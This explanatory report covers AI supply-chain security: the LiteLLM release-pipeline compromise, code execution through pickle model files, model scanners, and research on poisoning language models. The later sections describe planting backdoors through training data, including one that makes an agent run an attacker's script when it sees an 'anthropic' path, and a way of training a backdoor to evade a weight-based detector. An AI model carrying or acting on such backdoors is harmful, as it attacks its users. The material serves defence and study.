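On 21 October the attacker tried to make the repository that controls releases take LiteLLM's source code from somewhere else. The attacker had stolen several identities, so one could propose a change and another could approve it. The release repository had stricter rules than that, and the proposal failed. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the rules and made the change directly. The pipeline now took its code from "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real "BerriAI/litellm", and a person skimming the settings could easily miss the extra hyphen.

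Releases had also required approval from the device in the office, but earlier that week the developers had relaxed this rule so that they could release more often and apply bug fixes to older versions. One engineer could now start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another, and the pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0.

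The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives most of the times below, and Jensen and Wang give the time the developers found out.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 October, 22:11–22:12 | The attacker runs code in two internal repositories to steal engineers' tokens |
| 21 October, 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides the protections and redirects the release pipeline |
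| 11:39–11:40 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious Docker images appear |
| 11:53–11:54 | The attacker deletes records of the pipeline's runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's developers learn of it |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the release |
| 14:20 | The last malicious Docker images are gone |

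The release was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and the Docker images were available for 2 hours and 34 minutes. It was before dawn in California, so the developers had to wake the people who could remove the images. As in March, an outsider raised the alarm.

Version 1.107.0 contained a file that runs each time Python starts, the same trick that had exposed 1.82.8. Singh (2026) found in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that it also installed a backdoor with the same trigger. The program stole passwords saved in browsers as well as the usual cloud credentials. Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* reports that it also took the provider keys stored in the LiteLLM gateway, even if no application had imported LiteLLM. PyTorchKR advises users to delete the malicious files before installing a clean version, rather than installing over them.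 Customers who used the company's private registry were not affected.

Early accounts of the break-in were partly wrong. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, correctly reported that the attacker had used stolen GitHub tokens to push and approve the release. But at the time, LiteLLM believed the attacker had found a token in the logs of a gateway exposed to the internet. Jensen and Wang's report of 23 October instead attributed the break-in to the leaked master key.

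### Why the March changes did not stop it

Most of the March changes protected the credentials for publishing a release. There was no longer a PyPI password to steal, and a compromised scanner could no longer reach the publishing stage. The October attacker needed neither a password nor a compromised scanner, because an owner of the GitHub organisation can change the instructions that the publishing stage follows. The signature on 1.107.0 was genuine because LiteLLM's own pipeline made it.

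The company had also not applied one of the lessons from March everywhere. Dholakia and Jaff had promised to reduce the number of secrets that automated jobs could access, but in October the attacker could still run a job in an internal repository and steal two engineers' tokens. Deleting thousands of old branches did not stop the attacker, because an owner can create new ones.

The relaxed approval rule made the attack easier, but the old rule might not have prevented it. Jensen and Wang point out that somebody with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed the rule anyway. They think the attacker used separate identities to leave fewer suspicious entries in the logs. Under the old rule, the attacker would have had to disable one more protection, which would have given the developers another chance to notice. The approval rule would have stopped the attack outright only if it had depended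 on something that no GitHub owner could change. Revoking the master key in May would have closed this route completely and taken far less work than rebuilding the pipeline.

### What changed after October

LiteLLM's developers immediately locked their public registries and removed every member from the GitHub organisation except one trusted account. They then assumed that the attacker had copied every credential the company owned, and began revoking all of them. After the March compromise, they had replaced only the affected credentials and those closely related to them.

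They also replaced the key used to sign Docker images. Since 15 November, starting with a development version of 1.111.0, LiteLLM has signed its releases without a stored key, so there is no signing key to steal. This would not have stopped the October attacker, who used the pipeline to do the signing.

Other measures deal with ordinary coding flaws, several of which researchers found in LiteLLM during 2026. LiteLLM says a review by the security company Trail of Bits, under a programme run with OpenAI, will lead to a series of fixes. Customers of a new private registry will receive the most serious fixes before the public does. LiteLLM says it is doing this because attackers can use AI agents to work out a flaw from its published fix. The arrangement leaves other users running the flawed version for longer.

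### Bad luck, or a common weakness?

Some of the mistakes were specific to LiteLLM. One key on a list was not revoked, an experimental tool held an owner's token, and the developers relaxed their approval rule in the same week as the attack. The attacker had been inside for 11 days by then and may have noticed the change, or the timing may have been luck. Nothing published shows that the same people carried out both attacks, and The Hacker News describes the October attacker as unknown.

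The conditions behind these mistakes are common. Any gateway that stores the keys to many AI services will attract thieves, whoever wrote it. Security scanners are also attractive targets because developers run them automatically and often give them wide access. AI coding agents create a newer version of the problem because they need some authority over a project's source code, and the easiest way to grant it is to give them a token a developer already has.

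LiteLLM has also published unusually detailed accounts of what went wrong, so its errors are easier to see than those of projects that publish less. Two compromises in one year do not prove that its security was worse than average.

Users could have avoided all three malicious versions by not installing any release less than a day old, since PyPI quarantined each one within three hours, even by the longest estimate. Dholakia and Jaff planned a similar waiting period for the packages in their own pipeline after March. A company that adopts such a rule needs a way to make exceptions for urgent security fixes.

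## How can loading a model file run someone else's code?

LiteLLM 1.82.8 and 1.107.0 ran malicious code through files that Python reads each time it starts. Some model files can also run code when a program loads them. An attacker can upload such a model to a public hub under a plausible name, without having to steal a maintainer's token or break into a build pipeline.

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) analysed 753 security discussions from AI projects and found that unsafe loading of saved files was among the most frequent issues.

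### A pickle file is a list of instructions

A model's weights are only numbers, so a file could store them as a labelled table. Python's pickle format is more complicated because it has to handle almost anything a Python program can create. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file is a small program that Python runs with a built-in interpreter.

The interpreter works through the file one instruction at a time and keeps partly built objects on a stack, adding and removing them at the top. Most instructions are harmless. For example, one puts a number on the stack, another gathers several items into a list, and the last one stops the process and returns whatever is on top.

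The danger comes from instructions that import and call functions. A function is a named piece of code, and a pickle file can name any function that Python can find on the computer. Libraries have a legitimate use for this. If an object is awkward to store directly, the library's author can choose a function that rebuilds it, for example by reading weights from another file. Python writes the function's name and inputs into the pickle file when someone saves the object, then calls the function with those inputs when someone else loads the file.

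The interpreter does not check whether the function has anything to do with restoring a model. Python includes functions that start other programs or delete files, and an attacker can write a pickle file that names one. The function runs during loading, before the developer can inspect the result, and it has all the permissions of the program that opened the file. In the online shop, a malicious model could copy the order database before the chatbot answered any customers. The rest of the file may still produce a working model, so the developers might notice nothing unusual.

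Security researchers have warned about this danger since 2011, but pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues looked at Hugging Face repositories (a model's page and its files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. About 21% of the models existed only as pickle files, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Kellas and colleagues identified formats from file names alone, while Qin and colleagues also tested doubtful files. Those tests ruled out only 580 of 10,125 candidates, so most of the gap between the two studies probably reflects the age of the repositories. New models seem to use pickle less often, but many people still download the old ones.

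### What safer formats and loaders remove

Hugging Face released an alternative format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file holds weight values and no instructions to import or call anything, so it cannot specify a function for the computer to run. Outside specialists have audited the format. GGUF, a format designed for loading and running models quickly, also limits a file to fixed kinds of data.

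To run a model, a program needs the weights, code that defines the architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses the weights), and often code that prepares the input. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) points out that sharing only the weights therefore shifts trust to these other components. Someone may also have altered the weights to make the model misbehave without any malicious code, and safetensors does not protect against that.

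Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle version in the same repository for older programs. A program that loads the pickle file gets no protection from the safetensors copy. In the study by Kellas and colleagues, repositories with both formats had 1.70 billion downloads a month.

PyTorch, the main toolkit for building models, has a weights-only mode for loading pickle files. This mode follows the instructions in the file but blocks calls to any function that isn't on a short approved list. PyTorch added the mode in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6, so programs that use versions 1.13 through 2.5 have to turn it on.

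The short list also blocks harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained at least one model that weights-only mode could not load. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Developers can approve extra functions, but they have to work out which ones are safe.

Some libraries turn the protection off instead. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this because its models need functions that aren't on PyTorch's list. People who follow Flair's instructions for loading a model therefore lose the protection without choosing to.

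### Code beside the model and inside the framework

Hugging Face's Transformers library includes the code for many model architectures. If a model uses a new architecture, its publisher can put the missing Python files in the model's repository. Transformers will download and run them if the developer loading the model sets trust_remote_code to true. Storing the weights in a safe format such as safetensors doesn't protect the developer in this case, because an attacker can put malicious code in the Python files instead.

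Such code is easier to review than a pickle file because any programmer can read it. But the repository's owner can change it later, so a review covers only the version the reviewer read. Nguyen and colleagues note that Hugging Face advises developers to review the code and specify an exact version to download, but that nothing forces them to do either.

An attacker can also use the functions of a framework, a toolkit such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or Keras. TensorFlow can save a model as a graph, a network of operations that the data passes through. Most of these operations do arithmetic, but some read files, write files or contact other computers. Ordinary projects need those operations, but a malicious publisher can also build them into a model.

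Digregorio and colleagues tested four demonstrations of this technique. One model sent a private file to another computer, and another revealed the user's network address. A third wrote a file that later Python programs would load by mistake, and the last gave an outsider a way to log in. These actions happened when the models ran, after loading had finished, so checking only the loading step would have missed them.

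Keras has a safe mode that is supposed to stop model files from running code. Early in 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-1550, that let a file in Keras's newer format run code during loading even with safe mode on. Hugging Face added detection rules from the security company Protect AI, but weeks later other scanners on the hub still missed examples of such files.

Digregorio and colleagues found another gap in Keras's safe mode while observing harmless models. One Keras component loads a separate TensorFlow model, which makes the file and network operations available again. They reported the gap privately to the Keras developers, who already knew about it.

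Actual attacks through these frameworks seem to be rare. In 2025 Kellas and colleagues knew of none that used TensorFlow's graph format. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) found 41 malicious models on Hugging Face, all in pickle or in formats that can contain pickle data. But only 0.8% of the models they scanned across three hubs were TensorFlow or Keras models, so their result cannot show that the other routes are safe.

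### How scanners judge a model

Hugging Face scans the models that people upload. JFrog, a security company, supplies one of the scanners, and Protect AI supplies another. According to JFrog, Hugging Face built a third, PickleScan, with Microsoft.

Many scanners read the instructions in a file without running them, and raise an alert if they find the name of a function on a list of those attackers often use. A match doesn't always mean the file is malicious. Python's getattr function, for instance, fetches a named part of an object. Attackers can use it to reach something dangerous, but rebuilding harmless image-recognition models from their files also requires it.

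A scanner can instead use a list of approved functions and reject any function not on it. This catches unfamiliar attacks, but a list that is too short also rejects harmless models. In a test by Qin and colleagues, Fickling, a scanner with a very short default list, flagged 99.5% of the harmless models it could read.

A scanner can also run the model on an isolated computer and record the files it opens, the programs it starts and the connections it makes. This takes longer and reveals only what happens during the test. A determined attacker can evade any of these scanners, so a clean result does not prove that a model is safe.

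### Testing three newer approaches

PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, creates a separate list of allowed functions for each library. It analyses the library's source code to find which kinds of object its models contain and which functions restore them. When someone loads a model, PickleBall blocks every function not on the list, adding about 2.6% to the loading time. An attacker could still try to combine allowed functions in a harmful way, but that is much harder than naming a dangerous one.

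DITTO follows the instructions in a pickle file but replaces each unapproved import or call with a placeholder, so nothing dangerous runs. It then selects the steps that involve those placeholders and uses a language model to check whether they look like part of restoring a model. In one image-recognition model, DITTO found that getattr was only fetching a part of the detector, and correctly classified the model as harmless. The three older scanners in the same test all flagged it.

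DITTO's accuracy depends on which language model makes the decision. With its default model it caught all 92 malicious files in the test, but with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24, which Qin and colleagues describe as obvious demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. In 7 of the 20 false alarms across three runs, the default model's explanation pointed to harmless behaviour, but it still labelled the file malicious.

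Digregorio and colleagues divide a model's use into phases, such as loading and running, and list what a normal model does to the computer in each phase. They call this lifecycle-aware analysis. They built the lists from 600 harmless models they generated themselves and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, checking each new entry by hand. The final lists had only 27 different entries because models that share a framework behave so similarly. Their tool warns about any action outside the list for the current phase. In one test, it detected all 31 demonstration attacks without any rules written for them.

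Ali and Case also watch models run, but their tool, ModelShield, looks for 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, such as reading a password file and then sending a similar amount of data to another computer.

| Tool | What it checks | Malicious models caught | Harmless models wrongly stopped or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Whether the library needs each function | 84 of 84 | 51 of 252 (20.2%) |
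| DITTO | What the risky instructions are for | 92 of 92 | About 7 of 959 (0.7%) |
| Lifecycle-aware analysis, with the team's own labels | Whether each action is normal for that phase | 59 of 59 | 0 of 275 |
| Lifecycle-aware analysis, with labels based on earlier work | The same | 59 of 80 (74%) | 0 of 254 |
| ModelShield | Whether actions match a harmful pattern | 47 of 84 (56%) | 0 of 252 |

Lifecycle-aware analysis has two rows because researchers disagree about what counts as malicious. Kellas and colleagues collected 84 malicious models, and Digregorio and colleagues relabelled 21 of them as harmless. Eighteen of the 21 did little more than print a message. Relabelling them makes sense if the question is whether a model damaged the computer. A hub might still want to remove such a file, because its author could make the computer run a chosen function and the next version might do something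 worse.

ModelShield's low detection rate has a similar cause. Of the 37 models it missed, 23 did nothing harmful when run. Another nine needed software or an operating system that the test computer lacked, and ModelShield caught five of those once Ali and Case installed the missing packages. Scanners that run the model can therefore miss a real attack because the test computer differs from the victim's.

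The perfect scores also deserve some caution because all these tests drew on the collection that Kellas and colleagues assembled, which supplied 83 of DITTO's 92 malicious files. The results show how well the tools handle a few dozen known examples, many of them demonstrations.

The share of malicious models in the tests was also far higher than on a real hub, which makes false alarms look less serious than they are. Suppose a hub receives 100,000 pickle files and 40 are malicious. A scanner as accurate as DITTO would catch all 40 but would also flag about 700 harmless files, so about one alert in 18 would be real. PickleScan wrongly flagged 28.7% of the harmless files in DITTO's test, which would mean about 28,700 false alarms on this hub.

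### Where 16,977 flagged models ended up

Nguyen and colleagues tracked 16,977 flagged models from Protect AI's database as it stood in January 2026. They searched public code on GitHub for the models' names, and looked for models that other people had fine-tuned from them and applications on Hugging Face that mentioned them.

| Place | Flagged models found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
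| Repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

The packages were mostly container images, like the Docker images that LiteLLM publishes. A company that installs one may receive code that uses a flagged model and never see the warning on the model's page.

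Nguyen and colleagues based their finding about missing origin checks on 195 distinct patterns in how a model's name moves through the code. In some, the name went straight to a loading function, while in others it passed through a variable, a helper function or a condition. The conditions checked practical matters, such as whether the program had already downloaded the file, but never the file's hash or publisher.

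They also examined 554 places where code loaded a flagged model, and concluded that 553 used a method that could trigger the problem behind the flag. In 272 cases the loading function had no safeguard against unsafe pickle files, and in 261 it offered one that the developer had left out or disabled. The other 20 involved unsafe loading in Keras or TensorFlow. Separately, 48 turned on trust_remote_code.

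The count of 261 cases probably overstates the danger. Nguyen and colleagues counted a call to PyTorch's loading function as unsafe if the code did not mention weights-only mode. That mode is now the default, so the same call is risky with an old version of PyTorch but protected with a new one.

The wider totals measure possible exposure, because a program can name a model without loading it. The most frequently mentioned model, a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing, appeared in 976 places, mainly in automated tests.

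Saving a fine-tuned model creates a new file, so malicious instructions in the original would not normally carry over, although they could already have run on the computer of the person who did the fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models more often inherit the unsafe format. Of the 24 models fine-tuned from the popular sentiment classifier, only four had switched to safetensors.

### How many flagged models are malicious?

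A scanner may flag a model only because its format or one of its functions could be dangerous. Ultralytics/YOLO11, an image-recognition model, has 100 derivatives in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, more than any other flagged model and nearly a quarter of the total. DITTO found a harmless use of getattr in the same model, so the flag looks like a false alarm, although the two teams may not have examined the same file.

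Hugging Face's own labels have the same problem. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns customers that a "Dangerous" label on Hugging Face does not mean JFrog has found the model to be malicious. JFrog first looks for models that run code during loading, then checks whether that code does any harm.

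In the most useful test of how often flagged models are malicious, Ali and Case ran four scanners on 10,000 models. At least one scanner flagged 565 of them, and manual inspection confirmed that eight of those (1.4%) were malicious. If the same share applied to the 16,977 models, about 240 would be malicious. Protect AI's database relies on different scanning, so this is only a rough estimate.

Several teams have counted malicious models directly. The figures for Zhao and colleagues (2024) come from Ali and Case's summary of their work.

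| Count | Models or files examined | Malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | More than 705,000 | 91 | About 1 in 7,700 |
| Digregorio and colleagues, repositories last updated in 2025 | 77,974 | 23 | About 1 in 3,400 |
| Ali and Case, uploads from 25 March to 5 May 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | About 1 in 2,600 |
| Ali and Case, continued scanning to 19 August 2026 | 224,164 | 105 | About 1 in 2,100 |

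The apparent rise in rates may not be real, because the first two teams used different methods and looked at different sets of models. The last two rows come from the same tool, but the difference between them could easily be chance.

All four counts are probably too low. Digregorio and colleagues checked only what happened during loading, but 19 of the 41 models in Ali and Case's first count acted only when run. ModelShield also missed three of the eight malicious models in the sample of 10,000. Eight in 10,000 is 1 in 1,250, about twice the rate ModelShield found by itself, though eight cases are too few for a precise estimate.

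Most of these models may not have been serious attacks. Ali and Case describe only four of their 146 as real-world malware, which suggests that many of the others were demonstrations or tests. One of the four claimed to be a version of Qwen2, a well-known language model, but its weights file was about 10 kilobytes, when a real one would have been about 300 megabytes. It stayed on the hub for three days without Hugging Face's scanners detecting it, and had 108 downloads. Another had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload, though some of those may have come from automated systems.

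Security companies' totals differ just as widely. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues across 51,700 of them. The four million may count some models more than once, because Nguyen and colleagues describe Protect AI's database as holding four million scans of 1.4 million repositories in April 2025. JFrog identified 495 malicious models on public registries, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Software Supply Chain Threats Escalate in 2026*. Protect AI's count of flagged models is about a hundred times larger, largely because it includes models that merely look risky.

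The 16,977 flags are therefore weak evidence that developers are using malicious models. The finding that checks are missing is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on whether the flags are correct. A program that loads a harmless model without checking its publisher or hash would also load a malicious replacement.

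## Can a model be made to misbehave while its files look clean?

A model in a safe format such as safetensors can't run code when a program loads it, but an attacker may still have influenced the model's behavior through its training data, its weights or the code that runs alongside it.

| Place | What the attacker must control | What the victim sees | What a test could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
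| Training data | A small part of the text that the developer collects | A model from a trusted developer, with normal scores | Suspicious documents, or the backdoor if a tester happens on the trigger |
| Weights | The training or fine-tuning of a model that the victim downloads | A file of numbers that performs normally | Sometimes the trigger, if the tester has the weights |
| Surrounding code | A package, script or settings file used with the model | The original weights, with the correct hash | A change in the code, or a gap between the model's answer and the one users receive |

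### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Most of the team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

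They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (another name for weights). The standard training set had about 20 tokens of text for each parameter, so the largest models were trained on about 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each set. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. This behaviour is harmless, and the team could measure it before a model had learned to answer questions.

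With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest training set was tiny:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest models. Reaching 0.1% of the largest set would have required about 155,000 documents of this length. Souly and her co-authors suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text.

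The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other tests. In one, a model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, a model learned through fine-tuning to obey harmful requests that included a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

However, 250 poisoned examples are not always enough. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to fine-tune a small model to secretly call outside tools. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, and success was common only with about 1,000 or more. Using too many also caused problems for the attacker, because the model could misbehave without the trigger once poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

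### Getting poisoned text into the training data

Souly's team put the documents into the training data themselves. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often an outsider could do so by posting comments on websites. They scanned 181,857 pages from a public archive of the web and found comment sections on 3.4%. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in stored copies of the pages, then processed the copies with tools developers use to prepare training data.

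About 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion to plain text. Filters for length, language and quality then let through 5.5% of the remaining pages. Multiplying the three figures gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 into the training set. Most of those attempts would fail because the page had no comment section, so an attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 comments.

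That probably overstates what an attacker could achieve, because spam protection on live sites would block some comments. The planted comments also averaged only 37.5 words, so 250 of them might have less effect than 250 much longer documents. Other developers' filters could let through more or less than the ones Graf's team used.

Developers could look for poisoned text before training, but judging each example separately can mislead them. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that some sets of poisoned examples failed to create a backdoor when used alone but created a reliable one when mixed with clean examples. If every example contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, nothing in the data shows which feature of the text the behaviour depends on. Adding clean examples of the same task, without the trigger, shows that it depends on the trigger. A developer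 who tested only the poisoned examples could therefore wrongly conclude that they were harmless.

### Does later training remove the backdoor?

After pretraining, the first stage of training, a model goes through shorter rounds that teach it to answer questions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. Souly's team did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic versions of these rounds. In the language-switching test, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

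Two studies from 2026 reached different answers. In one, Graf's team poisoned models to prefer one company to a competitor, such as Boeing to Airbus. Poisoning 0.1% of the training text raised the largest model's preference for the attacker's chosen company by 19.0 percentage points. That model had 1.3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on clean data cut the increase to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, the increase fell less, from 18.6 to 7.4 points.

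Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous backdoor in models by poisoning their pretraining data. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The trigger was a folder path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers. When the agent encountered such a path, it was meant to download a script from the attacker's website and run it.

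After all the clean training, the largest model produced the malicious command for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the two smaller ones. A request counted if the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a model that produced it in about 8% of them would reach the same score. The measure still suits an agent with many users, because the attacker needs only one success. On ordinary requests the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they scored as well as clean models on tests of ability.

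Poisoned documents worked much better when they stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix, than when they imitated conversations (92.7% versus 3.2% in the largest model). Hu's team suggests that the prose taught the model a supposed fact that later training did not correct. These documents are also harder to filter out.

The high score came from poisoning 0.1% of the text, or roughly 500,000 documents. The team tried smaller amounts only with a different trigger, a rare string of punctuation marks. With 2,500 documents, that backdoor worked on 1.4% of requests in a single training run, compared with 20.0% at the full amount. The experiments so far do not show that 250 documents could make an agent attack its user.

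The two studies also found opposite results for model size. Larger models lost more of the effect in Graf's experiment but kept more of it in Hu's. One possible reason is that Graf's poison changed a general preference, which ordinary fine-tuning examples can influence. Hu's rule applied only when a trigger was present, and clean examples would rarely, if ever, contain that trigger. Both teams used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so neither result establishes what would happen in those models.

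### How a backdoor passes from one model to another

Someone who publishes a model controls all of its training, so they don't need to hide anything on the web. If the online shop starts from a hobbyist's version of a language model, the hobbyist could have planted a backdoor during fine-tuning. Malicious instructions in a pickle file would normally disappear when the shop saved its own version, but a backdoor in the weights might remain.

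Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights when its answers differ from the desired ones. The shop's old customer conversations don't contain the trigger, so the model never shows the bad behaviour during fine-tuning, and the training doesn't directly correct it. The backdoor may still weaken as the weights change for other reasons.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), an agent's backdoor worked every time before fine-tuning on clean data. Afterwards it worked 40% of the time in a model with 7 billion parameters and 49% of the time in one with 3 billion. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, the rates rose to 44% and 55%. A backdoor designed to last worked 81% and 74% of the time.

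Later training can disable a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a backdoor from fine-tuning stopped working after clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. But the same type of training had almost no effect on the backdoors in Hu's agents, so the shop can't assume that its own fine-tuning has removed a backdoor.

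Backdoors can also spread through distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) tested this with 10 poisoned samples, 1% of the total. A student the same size as its teacher had hardly learned the backdoor after eight passes through the data, but after 16 passes it responded to the trigger about 67% of the time. With the same share of poisoned samples, students smaller than their teachers did not learn the backdoor.

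### Finding a trigger nobody has told you about

Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, and testers can't feasibly guess a phrase of several words when each word could be one of tens of thousands. Researchers have therefore looked for other signs of a backdoor.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three signs that a model has a backdoor. First, when a trigger appears, the model puts most weight on it and little on the rest of the request, and its answer becomes unusually predictable. Second, backdoored models tend to output the examples used to poison them. A tester can often obtain fragments of these examples by giving the model only the formatting marks that normally surround a conversation. Third, part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the tester doesn't need the exact phrase. Microsoft's scanner collects the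 leaked fragments, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by these signs.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed response. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in five. It also found a working trigger in most of the six models that had learned to write insecure code, which are harder to detect because their output varies. The models had at most 14 billion parameters. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defences.

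Larger tests have been less encouraging. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their simplest method tried about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often each produced the feared behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had added it to the list. A real tester's list might not include the trigger, so the method would probably do worse in practice. Methods that built a trigger from scratch never found the right one. They found phrases that would make many models misbehave, with or without a backdoor.

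The feared behaviour can also be too easy to produce. In one model meant to label requests safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label, so it meant little that the real trigger ranked first. The backdoors changed average scores on standard tests by no more than about 2.5%, though scores on a test of truthfulness sometimes changed by up to 10%. An unexpected change in those scores could be a reason to investigate.

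*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's, leaving only the changes made by fine-tuning. It measures how strongly those changes act on each token in the vocabulary, then compares the results with those from several harmless fine-tuned versions, because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly even without a backdoor. In one example the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

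The method's top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, which used two small models. Khilar then tried to defeat the method by adding a penalty to the attacker's training for the pattern that the method measures. The method found none of the triggers in these backdoors, which still worked every time. Finding a trigger also doesn't necessarily show how to remove the backdoor. One backdoor still worked 97% of the time after the weights that the method had examined were restored to their original values.

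Weight analysis also "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures", according to the final report of TrojAI, a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models (quoted by Khilar). Khilar's review also covers proofs that someone who constructs certain kinds of network directly can hide a backdoor from any practical examination of the weights. These proofs don't cover an attacker who has to create the backdoor by training on poisoned examples, and one researcher argues that backdoors made that way should be recoverable.

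A customer who reaches a model only through a company's online service can't use backdoor detection methods that need the model's weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested an alternative that repeatedly feeds a model's answers back to it and watches for a trigger. Detection rates for six backdoored models ranged from 0% to 7%.

Catching the behaviour may be easier than finding the trigger. The defence in *SilentCall* checks each tool call as the agent makes it. In a test of about 10,000 cases, it caught all the hidden calls and raised false alarms on 1.73% of harmless ones. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 harmless calls a day would produce about 17 false alarms. Companies can also limit the commands an agent may run, which reduces the harm even if nobody discovers the backdoor. These measures help less when the hidden behaviour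 is a biased answer, because the agent takes no forbidden action.

### Leaving the weights alone

An attacker can also alter what users receive without changing the model. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) shows how a compromised Python package could do this. Packages in the same Python program share memory, so one package can replace a value or function that belongs to another. In a harmless demonstration, a package changed PyTorch's stored value of pi to 3.0, and any part of the program that later used that value got the wrong number.

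A real attacker would replace something more useful, such as a function that protects the model from deceptive inputs. The weights on disk would keep their correct hash. The malicious package also wouldn't need to read private files or contact another computer, which are actions that many security tools look for.

The attacker has to compromise only one of the packages the application loads. Gao's team counted 305 direct and transitive dependencies for Hugging Face's Transformers library, compared with 14 for requests, a popular package for web connections. Testing the model separately would find nothing wrong. The shop would have to test the whole chatbot, with the packages it uses, on the kind of input that triggers the attack.

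*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack that leaves the model unmodified and alters its wrapper, the code that turns a user's question into a request to the model and formats the answer. The wrapper usually reads a separate settings file. The attacker bundles the model with an altered wrapper and settings file, then uploads the bundle to a public site.

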